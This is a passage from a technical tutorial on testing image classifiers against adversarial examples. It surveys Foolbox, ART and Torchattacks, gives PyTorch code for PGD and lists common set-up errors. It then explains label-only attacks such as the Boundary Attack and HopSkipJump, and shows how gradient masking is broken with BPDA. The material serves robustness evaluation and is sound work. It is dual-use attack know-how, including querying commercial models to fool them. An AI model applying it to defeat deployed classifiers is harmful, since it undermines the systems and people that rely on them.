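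Foolbox's version number has three parts, as in 3.3.4. Under the 2017 rules, a change that could affect benchmark results had to raise at least the second number, so two models could be compared if they were tested with versions that shared the first two numbers. CleverHans had a stricter rule, under which a bug fix that altered benchmark results raised the first number.

Foolbox releases did not always follow the project's version-numbering rule. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, version 3.3.1 contained a "serious" fix to the salt-and-pepper noise attack, and version 3.3.3 fixed a bug that had kept the AdamPGD attack, added in 3.3.2, from using the Adam optimizer. Both fixes could change results, yet only the third number went up. Anyone comparing Foolbox results should therefore check all three numbers.

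### ART and Torchattacks

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM researchers introduced in 2018, covers much more than Foolbox. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes support for neural networks in several frameworks and for other kinds of model, such as decision trees and support vector machines. The library's defences include adversarial training, JPEG compression or smoothing of images before classification, and detectors for suspicious inputs. When a user attaches a preprocessing defence such as JPEG compression to a model, ART computes or approximates the gradient through it, so that the attack takes the defence into account.

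Foolbox deals only with attacks that alter a model's inputs, which security researchers call evasion, but ART soon expanded to other threats. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM donated the project to the Linux Foundation in 2020, and version 1.4 also covered poisoning, extraction and inference. Poisoning corrupts the training data, extraction steals a model by querying it, and inference recovers private information about the training data.

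Torchattacks, from 2020, is narrower because it works only with PyTorch, the framework that Facebook's researchers developed. Each attack takes a line or two of code. The first report on *Torchattacks* lists nine attack methods, most of them variants of FGSM and PGD. The library requires colour values between 0 and 1, so any normalisation should go inside the model as an extra layer. It can also convert its adversarial examples to whole-number colour values. This matters because an image file normally stores 256 levels per colour, and rounding to those levels can erase a very small change.

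### The 2020 rewrite

The first version of Foolbox was slow because its attacks used NumPy, a numerical library that runs on the CPU, while the networks usually ran on a GPU. Each PGD step copied the image to the GPU, computed the gradient there, copied the gradient back and updated the image on the CPU.

*EagerPy* (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020) replaced NumPy with a thin layer that keeps the framework's own arrays where they are and passes each operation to that framework. For example, x.square().sum().sqrt(), which computes an ℓ2 length, runs as PyTorch code on a PyTorch array and as TensorFlow code on a TensorFlow array. Gradients were the hardest part to unify. PyTorch attaches a gradient to an array after a backward pass, TensorFlow records operations on a "tape", and JAX, a newer Google framework, takes a function and returns another that computes its gradient. EagerPy uses JAX's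 approach for all three.

Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Foolbox Native*, rewrote every attack on top of EagerPy. Foolbox 3, the resulting version, processes whole batches of images at once and uses a single implementation of each attack for all three frameworks. They argue that ART, which followed the original Foolbox design, still has the old speed penalty. The ART paper supports this for version 1.0.0, whose prediction and gradient functions return NumPy arrays.

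The rewrite also changed how attacks use the perturbation budget, ε. PGD no longer searches by itself for the smallest budget that works. Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, a guide for contributors, distinguishes two base types of attack. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD runs separately for every ε the user supplies. A minimum-norm attack such as Carlini and Wagner's runs once, and Foolbox compares the distance it found with each ε.

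The table compares the toolkits. Its last column covers only Foolbox and ART, the two that support several frameworks.

| Toolkit | Frameworks | Attacks | Defences | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans 2.1.0 (2018) | TensorFlow | mostly gradient-based | adversarial training | – |
| Foolbox 3 | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | gradient-based, decision-based, noise and blur | none | newest release from 2024, little activity |
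| ART 1.20 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn and others | evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | training, preprocessing, detection | newest release from July 2025 |
| Torchattacks (2020) | PyTorch | gradient-based | none | – |

### Testing a fine-tuned ResNet with Foolbox 3

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and wants its robust accuracy at several ℓ∞ budgets. The code below follows the steps of Foolbox's `single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py`, a sample script for an ImageNet network. `FineTunedResNet` is the developer's own model class, which enlarges each image from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 before the first layer. `images` holds test images with colour values from 0 to 1, and `labels` holds their true class numbers.

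```python
import torch
import foolbox as fb

net = FineTunedResNet()
net.load_state_dict(torch.load("resnet_cifar10.pt", weights_only=True))
net.eval()

std = [0.229, 0.224, 0.225]
mean = [0.485, 0.456, 0.406]
stats = dict(axis=-3, mean=mean, std=std)
fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(net, bounds=(0, 1), preprocessing=stats)
print("clean accuracy:", fb.accuracy(fmodel, images, labels))

budgets = [0.0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255]
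pgd = fb.attacks.LinfPGD()
raw, clipped, success = pgd(fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=budgets)
print("robust accuracy:", 1 - success.float().mean(dim=-1))
```

eval() puts the network in evaluation mode, which turns off behaviour meant only for training. The bounds are the lowest and highest valid colour values. The attack clips the picture to this range, which also sets the unit for ε. With bounds of (0, 255), the largest budget in the list would be 8 instead of 8/255. The preprocessing argument makes Foolbox subtract the ImageNet means and divide by the standard deviations after the attack has altered the picture, so the budget applies to the colour values before normalisation. The setting axis=-3 specifies the array dimension that holds the colour channels.

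The next check, before any attack, is clean accuracy. It should match the accuracy the developer measured on the same images after fine-tuning. If it doesn't, the attack results are not worth reading yet.

The attack returns three things. The raw output may exceed the budget for some attacks, while Foolbox guarantees that the clipped images stay within it. The success array has one row per budget and one column per image. This invented example has five images:

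| Budget | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | yes | no | no | 80% |
| 1/255 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 40% |
| 8/255 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0% |

Robust accuracy is one minus the share of "yes" in a row. Image 3 counts as a successful attack at a budget of zero because the model misclassified the original image. A tester who wants the attack success rate only among correctly classified images has to leave out image 3.

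The first row should reproduce the clean accuracy, and robust accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. PGD starts over for each ε, so it can fail at 4/255 on an image where it succeeded at 2/255. The smaller change is still valid under the larger budget, so the tester should count the attack as successful at 4/255 too. The sample script also checks the results by running the clipped images through the model again, recomputing the accuracy and printing the size of each change.

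The sample script uses 16 images, so one image shifts its result by more than six percentage points. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus three points. Seven of the script's budgets are above zero but below 1/255. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so the code above uses whole multiples of 1/255.

### Default step counts

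LinfPGD() with no arguments hides several choices. Foolbox's documentation gives these defaults:

| Attack | Type | Default effort | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD | fixed-budget | 40 steps, random start | ε/30 |
| ℓ2 PGD | fixed-budget | 50 steps, random start | ε/40 |
| ℓ∞ iterative FGSM | fixed-budget | 10 steps, no random start | ε/5 |
| DeepFool | minimum-norm | at most 50 steps | set by the attack |
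| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | minimum-norm | 9 searches of up to 10,000 steps | 0.01 |
| Boundary Attack | minimum-norm | at most 25,000 steps | adapts |

Testing five budgets at 40 steps each takes 200 gradient computations per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack may take up to 90,000, but it covers every budget in a single run and can stop its searches early.

The ℓ∞ PGD defaults appear to come from MNIST. The documentation derives the step size from 0.01 / 0.3, and Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps at ε = 0.3 in one of their MNIST tests. Forty steps of ε/30 can move a colour value by at most 1.33ε, but the random start may put it as far as 2ε from the opposite limit, so about a third of the values would not reach the limit even if the gradient always pointed the same way. Torchattacks uses 10 steps of 2/255 for its default budget of 8/255, which is enough to cross the whole range. The difference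 rarely matters for an undefended network, which usually misclassifies the image long before the colour values reach the limit. If a model seems robust, LinfPGD(steps=200) is an easy next test.

"PGD" in a results table can refer to quite different attacks, so a report should give the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts, even when the tester kept the defaults.

### Set-up errors that fine-tuned models invite

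A fine-tuned model combines someone else's backbone with a new last layer, new images and often new preprocessing code. Mistakes in combining these parts can distort a test even when the attack code is correct.

Normalisation causes several of them. Some developers build it into the model, while others leave it to the code that loads the images. If the model already normalises its input and the tester also fills in Foolbox's preprocessing argument, the input is normalised twice. A fully saturated red value of 1 becomes 2.25 after one pass and 7.7 after two, far outside the range used in training. If neither the model nor Foolbox normalises the input, the network receives values between 0 and 1 instead of the roughly −2 to 2.6 it was trained on. Both mistakes usually lower clean accuracy, so the tester may notice them.

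Setting ε in the wrong unit does not change clean accuracy. If the tester normalises the images first and sets the bounds to the normalised range, for example, the same ε allows smaller changes to the original images. With images on the 0 to 255 scale, ε = 8/255 would allow changes of about 0.03 of a colour step, and almost any model would look robust. Since version 3.3.3, Foolbox checks that the images lie within the stated bounds. This check detects normalised images with bounds of (0, 1), but it does not detect a wrong ε when the images and bounds match.

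Resizing can also change the test without affecting clean accuracy. The tester can let the attack alter the 32 × 32 picture, as in the code above, or the enlarged 224 × 224 version. With an ℓ∞ budget and ordinary bilinear enlargement, any permitted change to the small picture stays within the budget after enlargement, and the large picture also allows fine patterns that no small picture could produce. The model's true robust accuracy is therefore equal or lower when the attack alters the enlarged picture.

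The effect of an ℓ2 budget, by contrast, depends on image size. If enlargement repeats each pixel in a 7 × 7 block, the ℓ2 length of a change grows sevenfold, so a budget of 0.5 on the enlarged image allows a change of only about 0.07 to the original. Testers who report ℓ2 results need to give the image size at which they applied the budget.

Wrong label order makes a model look worse than it is. PyTorch's standard folder loader numbers classes by sorting the folder names as text, so a folder called "10" comes before one called "2". If the test code uses another order, the model's correct answers are counted as errors and then as successful attacks. A complete mix-up is obvious, because clean accuracy falls to around chance or below. Swapping two of ten equally common classes is easier to miss, because it would reduce a clean accuracy of 92% to about 74%, which a tester might blame on poor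 fine-tuning.

A network left in training mode is harder to diagnose, because its behaviour can change from one pass to the next. Dropout switches off random units, so the same image can get different labels on successive passes, and the gradient varies too. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, uses the current batch's statistics instead of the averages stored during training, so an image's label can depend on which other images share its batch. PyTorch also updates the stored averages on every pass in this mode, so a 40-step attack gradually alters the model being tested. Freezing the backbone's weights does not prevent this, because the stored averages are not trainable weights.

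Fine-tuning scripts normally switch the model to training mode at the start of each epoch, so a test that runs right after fine-tuning needs its own call to eval(). Since version 2.3.0, Foolbox has warned users each time they use a PyTorch model in training mode. ART has a separate setting for the mode, which is undefined until the user sets it.

### The toolkits in 2026

Foolbox still installs and has many users, but its development has largely stopped. According to Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS*, a listing of the project's packages, version 3.3.4 was still the latest release in June 2026. It dates from the first half of 2024. On PyPI, the main index of Python packages, Rauber and colleagues write that they test with PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, both more than four years old, and that newer versions should generally work. Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native*, a 2026 profile of the code repository,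 shows about 2,900 GitHub stars but no commits in the preceding year. EagerPy has gone longer without a release, with its latest dated 8 August 2021 according to piwheels' *eagerpy*.

The risk of using an old release is that it may not work correctly with newer frameworks. The attacks themselves are not wrong because of their age, since the mathematics of PGD has not changed. A tester with a current PyTorch version can check for problems by first running the same code on a network whose robust accuracy is already known. Foolbox lists more than 40 attacks but does not include AutoAttack, so a tester who wants it has to get it elsewhere.

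ART is more up to date. Version 1.20.0 added support for recent YOLO models, which locate objects in images, and dropped support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Version 1.20.1 followed on 7 July 2025 and was still the latest in June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The project had therefore gone nearly a year without a release, after averaging one about every five weeks.

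ART also has a security flaw in all versions up to 1.20.1, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), published on 12 May. The flaw is in a component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs as automated pipelines. The component opens model files with PyTorch's torch.load function but does not set weights_only=True, the option that restricts loading to weights and other simple data. Without that restriction, a model file can contain code that runs as soon as the component opens it. An attacker who can place a file in the pipeline's storage, or redirect the pipeline to another file, can run code on the machine that performs the robustness test. OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 31229* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10, or critical.

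The record concerns only the Kubeflow component, which ordinary scripts that run ART's attacks do not use. The same danger exists in any test script that loads an untrusted model file, including a backbone or fine-tuned checkpoint from a public site, without the weights_only=True restriction, so the sample code above sets it.

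## From 2018: attacks that see only the predicted label

The attacks of 2013 to 2017 follow the model's gradient, which a developer can remove. Defensive distillation did so by accident. A processing step with no slope, such as rounding every pixel to black or white, does it directly. Many deployed systems also return only a label, without probabilities. The attacks in this section, from 2018 onward, need only that label to search for a small change that fools the model.

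Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued against this belief in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They conceded that existing attacks had simple counters. Some attacks estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and recording how the model's probabilities change, but random elements such as dropout spoil the estimate. Others need no scores because they train a substitute model and attack that, but this requires similar training data, and developers can train their networks to resist such attacks. Because of these counters, testers could not tell whether an attack failed because the model was robust or because the attack was weak. Brendel and colleagues therefore built a decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted label, and made it work on ImageNet networks.

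### The Boundary Attack

Gradient attacks usually start at or near the original image and move away until the label changes. The Boundary Attack starts far away, at an image that the model already misclassifies, and moves towards the original while the label stays wrong.

1. **Start.** Draw every colour value at random between 0 and 255, and repeat until the model gives a wrong label. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class.
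2. **Step sideways.** Take a small step in a random direction, then project the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image. The distance to the original stays the same.
3. **Step inwards.** Move a small fraction of the remaining distance towards the original.
4. **Accept or reject.** Keep the new image if the model still misclassifies it. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
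5. **Adapt the step sizes.** Adjust both steps according to how often they succeed, and return to step 2.

At a small enough scale, the decision boundary looks flat, so about half of random sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the step is too long for the local curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens it. If half or more do, the attack lengthens it. The attack also shortens the inward step when it fails too often. Near the closest boundary point the attack can reach, almost every inward step restores the correct label, and the search ends when the inward step has shrunk to almost nothing.

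Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with gradient attacks on 250 ImageNet images, measuring the median squared change per colour value. They separately counted passes through the network and averaged the counts over 20 images.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Median squared change | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – |
| DeepFool | 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 | 37 |
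| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,200,000 | 0 |

In ℓ2 length, the Boundary Attack's median change was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and a third shorter than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The second comparison deserves some caution because Carlini and Wagner's code was left at its default settings and did worse than DeepFool, whereas Carlini and Wagner had found their attack much better than DeepFool on Inception v3. The table is good evidence that an attack using only labels can find changes about as small as those found with gradients, but it doesn't show that the Boundary Attack beats a well-tuned gradient attack. In targeted tests on VGG-19, another ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack's changes were about 32% longer than Carlini and Wagner's.

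Defensive distillation stopped FGSM completely but gave little protection against the Boundary Attack. The attack still succeeded, with changes 8% larger than on an ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10. Even the CIFAR-10 changes averaged less than one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

The experimenters also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. They found adversarial examples, but most had a mean squared change between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which corresponds to roughly 8 to 25 colour steps per value. These changes were far larger than on the ImageNet networks, and some of the images looked slightly noisy.

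The drawback is the 1.2 million queries per image. An attacker who only wants a change too faint to notice needs far fewer, but still so many that most later work on decision-based attacks has tried to reduce the number.

### HopSkipJump: estimating the direction of the boundary

The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, even though a failure also shows which side of the boundary a point is on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) designed HopSkipJumpAttack, usually called HopSkipJump, to use both successes and failures. Each iteration has three stages.

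The attack first finds the boundary by binary search. It tests the midpoint between the original and a misclassified image, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. With the published stopping rule for ℓ2, the search takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for a 224 × 224 image.

It then estimates the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly from the correctly classified side to the misclassified side. Let z be the point on the boundary and u₁ to u_B random directions of length 1. The attack tests the points z + r·u_b for a very small distance r, and sets φ to +1 where the model misclassifies the point and to −1 where it does not. The estimate is

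v = (1/B) · Σ φ(z + r·u_b) · u_b.

The average includes each direction, reversing those that lead back to the right label. Binary search never stops exactly on the boundary, so most probes may get the same label. To reduce the resulting noise, the final version subtracts the mean φ from each φ value and divides by B − 1 instead of B.

In the last stage, the attack steps from z along v. In iteration t, it first tries a step equal to z's distance from the original divided by √t, then halves the step until the model misclassifies the new image. The next binary search moves that image back towards the original, usually to a closer boundary point. To minimise ℓ∞ distance instead, the attack steps along the signs of v and moves back by clipping each value.

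The linear classifier used earlier to explain the norms, with score 3x₁ − 4x₂ and original image (1, 0.5), can show one iteration. The shortest ℓ2 change that reaches its boundary has length 0.2, but the attacker sees only labels. Suppose the attack starts from the misclassified point (0.2, 0.4). Binary search finds the boundary at (0.6, 0.45), at a distance of 0.403 from the original. Four probes around that point give these answers:

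| Direction u | Misclassified? | φ | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | no | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | yes | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | yes | +1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | no | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The last column averages to (−0.3, 0.6). The true normal points along (−0.6, 0.8), so the estimate from four yes-or-no answers is off by about 10 degrees. A step of length 0.403 along the estimate leads to (0.42, 0.81), which is misclassified. Binary search back towards the original then stops at (0.805, 0.604), at a distance of 0.221. One iteration has nearly halved the change, which is now about a tenth larger than the minimum.

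Real images are much harder because they have so many dimensions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) calculate the accuracy of such sign-based estimates in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. With q mutually perpendicular probes in d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction averages (1 + (2/π)(q − 1)) / d. A hundred probes give a typical cosine of about 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and only 0.02 for a 224 × 224 image. HopSkipJump's probes are independent rather than perpendicular, but the difference is small in so many dimensions. The attack uses 100 probes in its first iteration and 100√t in iteration t, so 1,000 queries are enough for only about five iterations.

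Chen and colleagues measured the median distance each attack had reached after a given number of queries, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Model and norm | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
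| ImageNet ResNet-50, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

HopSkipJump is more efficient, but its results depend heavily on the query limit. After 1,000 queries, the median ℓ∞ distance on ImageNet was 0.057, well above the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031. A tester who stopped at that point would credit an undefended ResNet-50 with more than 50% robust accuracy on correctly classified images.

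After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation is still 0.84. The Boundary Attack's long run on a ResNet-50 corresponds to a median of about 0.12, roughly a seventh of that, although the two experiments used different images. Chen and colleagues describe untargeted HopSkipJump as comparable to Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. But their reference value of 0.96 comes from targeted attacks, which need larger changes. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted average on Inception v3 was 0.32.

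### The Pointwise Attack and simple noise

The Boundary Attack minimises ℓ2 distance, and HopSkipJump minimises ℓ2 or ℓ∞. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise Attack for ℓ0. The attack adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the model misclassifies the image. It then restores each altered pixel to its original value if the image stays misclassified, and ends when it can't restore any more.

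In ten runs, this attack had to alter a median of 9 pixels to fool an ordinary MNIST network, compared with 44 for salt-and-pepper noise alone. It had to alter only 4 to fool the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so by this measure that network was less robust than the ordinary one. The result is compatible with the network's ℓ∞ robustness, but it is a reason to test a model in more than one norm.

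Rauber and colleagues also describe Foolbox attacks that add uniform, Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise and search for the smallest amount that changes the label. These attacks don't use earlier predictions to choose a direction. On the ordinary MNIST network, Gaussian noise needed a median ℓ2 length of 5.2, almost five times as much as the best attack. Noise attacks are a useful sanity check, because a gradient attack that needs larger changes than random noise is almost certainly broken.

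### What scores add

The predicted label changes only at the decision boundary, so an attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from most small steps elsewhere. Scores also change away from the boundary, so an attacker who sees them can keep and build on a step that lowers the probability of "cat" from 95% to 90%, even though the label is still "cat".

The Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), searches for adversarial images by making random changes, without estimating a gradient. In its ℓ∞ version, every colour value starts at the upper or lower limit of its permitted range, in a pattern of random vertical stripes one pixel wide. The attack then picks a random square and, for each colour channel, moves all the values inside it to one of the two limits. It keeps the change if the true class's score falls relative to the highest score of any other class, and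 undoes it otherwise. The squares start at about 50 pixels across for a 224 × 224 image and get smaller on a fixed schedule.

At a budget of 0.05, about 13 colour steps, the Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on every image the network had classified correctly out of 1,000, with a median of 11 queries and an average of 73. HopSkipJump's median distance on a similar network was still above 0.05 after 1,000 queries. On VGG-16 the Square Attack's median was a single query, so the stripes it starts with were usually enough on their own.

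The design suits convolutional networks, whose filters each process a small square patch. When the attack changed the same number of scattered pixels instead of squares, its average on the ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 339. Many fine-tuned models now use vision transformers, which process images differently. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) introduces an attack with a much lower median query count than the Square Attack on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and attributes the difference to the stripes.

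### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent ℓ2 attacks often search over directions instead of images. They look for the direction from the original image in which the label first changes at the shortest distance. Measuring this distance for one direction takes a full binary search, but comparing two nearby directions takes one query. The attack moves along the new direction by the distance measured for the old one and checks the label. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

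Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) improved this search in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*. Their method, Prior-OPT, adds gradients from surrogate models (other networks the attacker can inspect) to the random directions it tests. Xu and colleagues added momentum in ARS-OPT, which estimates the slope at a point slightly ahead, chosen from the current direction and the accumulated earlier moves. PARS-OPT also uses surrogate models.

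ARS-OPT-S, a variant without surrogates, draws its probes from coarse patterns with 9,408 values instead of the image's full 150,528. By the formula above, this raises the typical cosine for 100 probes from 0.02 to about 0.08 if the useful direction is also mostly coarse. QEBA, a 2020 refinement of HopSkipJump, also searches a smaller space.

The table gives the mean ℓ2 distances that Xu and colleagues reported for 1,000 ImageNet images. The targets were Swin, a vision transformer, and Inception-v4, a convolutional network.

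| Attack | Surrogates | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 | Inception-v4, 2,000 | Inception-v4, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 45.86 | 10.64 | 44.53 | 11.65 |
| QEBA | none | 31.11 | 7.02 | 16.54 | 3.66 |
| ARS-OPT-S | none | 23.04 | 3.99 | 25.02 | 3.92 |
| Prior-OPT | two | 17.98 | 4.90 | 13.42 | 3.12 |
| PARS-OPT | two | 12.73 | 3.23 | 9.91 | 3.05 |

PARS-OPT did best in all four columns, and on Swin its mean distance was smaller after 4,000 queries (6.11) than HopSkipJump's after 10,000. Among attacks without surrogates, ARS-OPT-S was well ahead of QEBA on Swin, but on Inception-v4 it was far behind after 2,000 queries and still slightly behind after 10,000. A new attack's advantage on one architecture may therefore not carry over to another. These figures are means, which a few difficult images can raise, so they are not comparable with the medians from Chen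 and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP ViT-L/14, a large model that learned to match images with captions. They counted an attack as successful if the perturbation's ℓ2 length stayed below √(0.001 · d), or about 12.3 for a 224 × 224 image. PARS-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 48.7% of images after 2,000 queries and 78.8% after 10,000. ARS-OPT without surrogates reached 16.2% and 30.7%. The limit is generous, since it allows every colour value to change by 8 steps, and the 30.7% reflects the difficulty of searching with few queries more than CLIP's robustness.

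Successful ℓ∞ changes usually push almost every value in the image to its limit, so the most efficient methods only choose a plus or minus sign for each value. Earlier attacks, RayS and ADBA, start with all plus signs, flip the signs in one block of values at a time, and keep a flip if it brings the boundary closer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes both the starting signs and the way they are flipped. Its attack, DPAttack, bases the starting pattern on the original image's mix of coarse and fine detail, which requires no queries. It then flips whole runs of equal signs, because the fixed blocks of the earlier attacks cut across them. This leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 runs to search in an ImageNet image instead of roughly 150,000 values.

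On a ResNet-50, DPAttack's new starting pattern crossed the boundary at a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.069, compared with 0.339 for ADBA's. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump needed about 1,000 queries to reach a similar distance. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack also succeeded more often than earlier label-only attacks against adversarially trained networks and CLIP models, particularly when queries were scarce.

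### Checking a white-box test

A developer testing a fine-tuned model has its weights and can run PGD, but a decision-based attack is still worth adding because it can succeed where gradient masking makes PGD fail. In Schott and colleagues' MNIST results, each type of attack clearly outperforms the other in some cases. The table gives median ℓ2 distances, and the lowest figure in each column is the most accurate.

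| Attack | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues' network | Network that rounds pixels to black or white |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Iterative gradient attack | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On the ordinary network, the Boundary Attack agreed with the gradient attacks, as a tester should hope. On Mądry and colleagues' network, it found changes less than a third as large as those found by the gradient attacks, which had missed most of the network's weakness to ℓ2 changes. The network was not trained to resist changes measured in that norm. Andriushchenko and colleagues confirmed this weakness on the same defence with their Square Attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, they measured 59.8% robust accuracy using PGD with 100 restarts, and 16.7% using one run of the Square Attack.

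In the last column, the Boundary Attack fails instead, doing barely better than noise. The rounding step has no useful gradient, so Schott and colleagues made the gradient attacks treat it as if it passed values through unchanged. With that adjustment, the gradient attacks needed changes of only 1.0. A decision-based attack is therefore an additional check and can't replace a gradient attack designed for the model.

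Randomness in a model also interferes with label-only attacks. HopSkipJump became unstable on a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, because points near the boundary can get a different label each time. Chen and colleagues had to make the binary search coarser, after which the attack succeeded on 82% of MNIST images within 2,000 queries at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

A sensible check for a fine-tuned classifier is to run HopSkipJump with ℓ∞ distance on perhaps 100 images that the model still classifies correctly after PGD at 8/255. At 20,000 queries per image, this takes two million forward passes, or a little over half an hour at 1,000 images a second. If HopSkipJump finds adversarial examples within 8/255 for more than a few of the images, the tester should look for a fault in the gradient attack before quoting any robust accuracy. If it finds none, the check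 adds only a little confidence, because HopSkipJump often ends at a distance well above the true minimum.

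## From 2018: false robustness and the rules for a reliable test

When a label-only attack fools a network with much smaller changes than a gradient attack needs, the likely cause is gradient masking. The adversarial examples exist, but following the network's gradients doesn't lead to them. In 2018, masking turned out to explain most of the robustness reported for a year's worth of new defences.

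### Seven of nine defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine methods from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued, without a mathematical proof, that its method withstood white-box attackers. Seven of the methods relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within each paper's limits on the attacker.

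The table lists four of the seven, with the accuracy under attack that the original papers reported.

| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | varies the image's size and position | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
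| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more plausible one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Of the other three, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network fell to 0%, and a detector of adversarial examples fell to 5%. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, kept 55% on MNIST.

The two methods that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), consistent with their own results.

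Masking can also weaken a defence that works. Buckman and colleagues combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The network had trained against a weak attack that could not get past the encoding, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

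Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The networks that Tramèr and colleagues had studied a year earlier instead learned to mask their gradients during one-step adversarial training. Obfuscated gradients come in three forms, each with its own remedy.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because part of the model has no slope. Thermometer encoding compares each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a series of thresholds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.63 both become 1111110000. Most small changes to a value don't change its code, so the gradient is zero. JPEG compression and rounding to fewer colour levels cause the same problem.

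The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forwards, including the step without a slope, so its predictions are correct. When it computes the gradient, it replaces that step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the step g returns an image close to its input, as compression does, the attack can treat it as if it returned the input unchanged. For a classifier f, this gives

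∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

The linear classifier from the earlier examples, with score 3x₁ − 4x₂ and image (1, 0.5), shows the effect. Suppose the model first rounds each value to the nearest tenth. Its true gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow. BPDA uses the gradient (3, −4) instead, so the attack lowers the first value and raises the second. With signed steps of 0.06, it proceeds as follows:

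| Step | Image | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.94, 0.56) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.62) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.3 |
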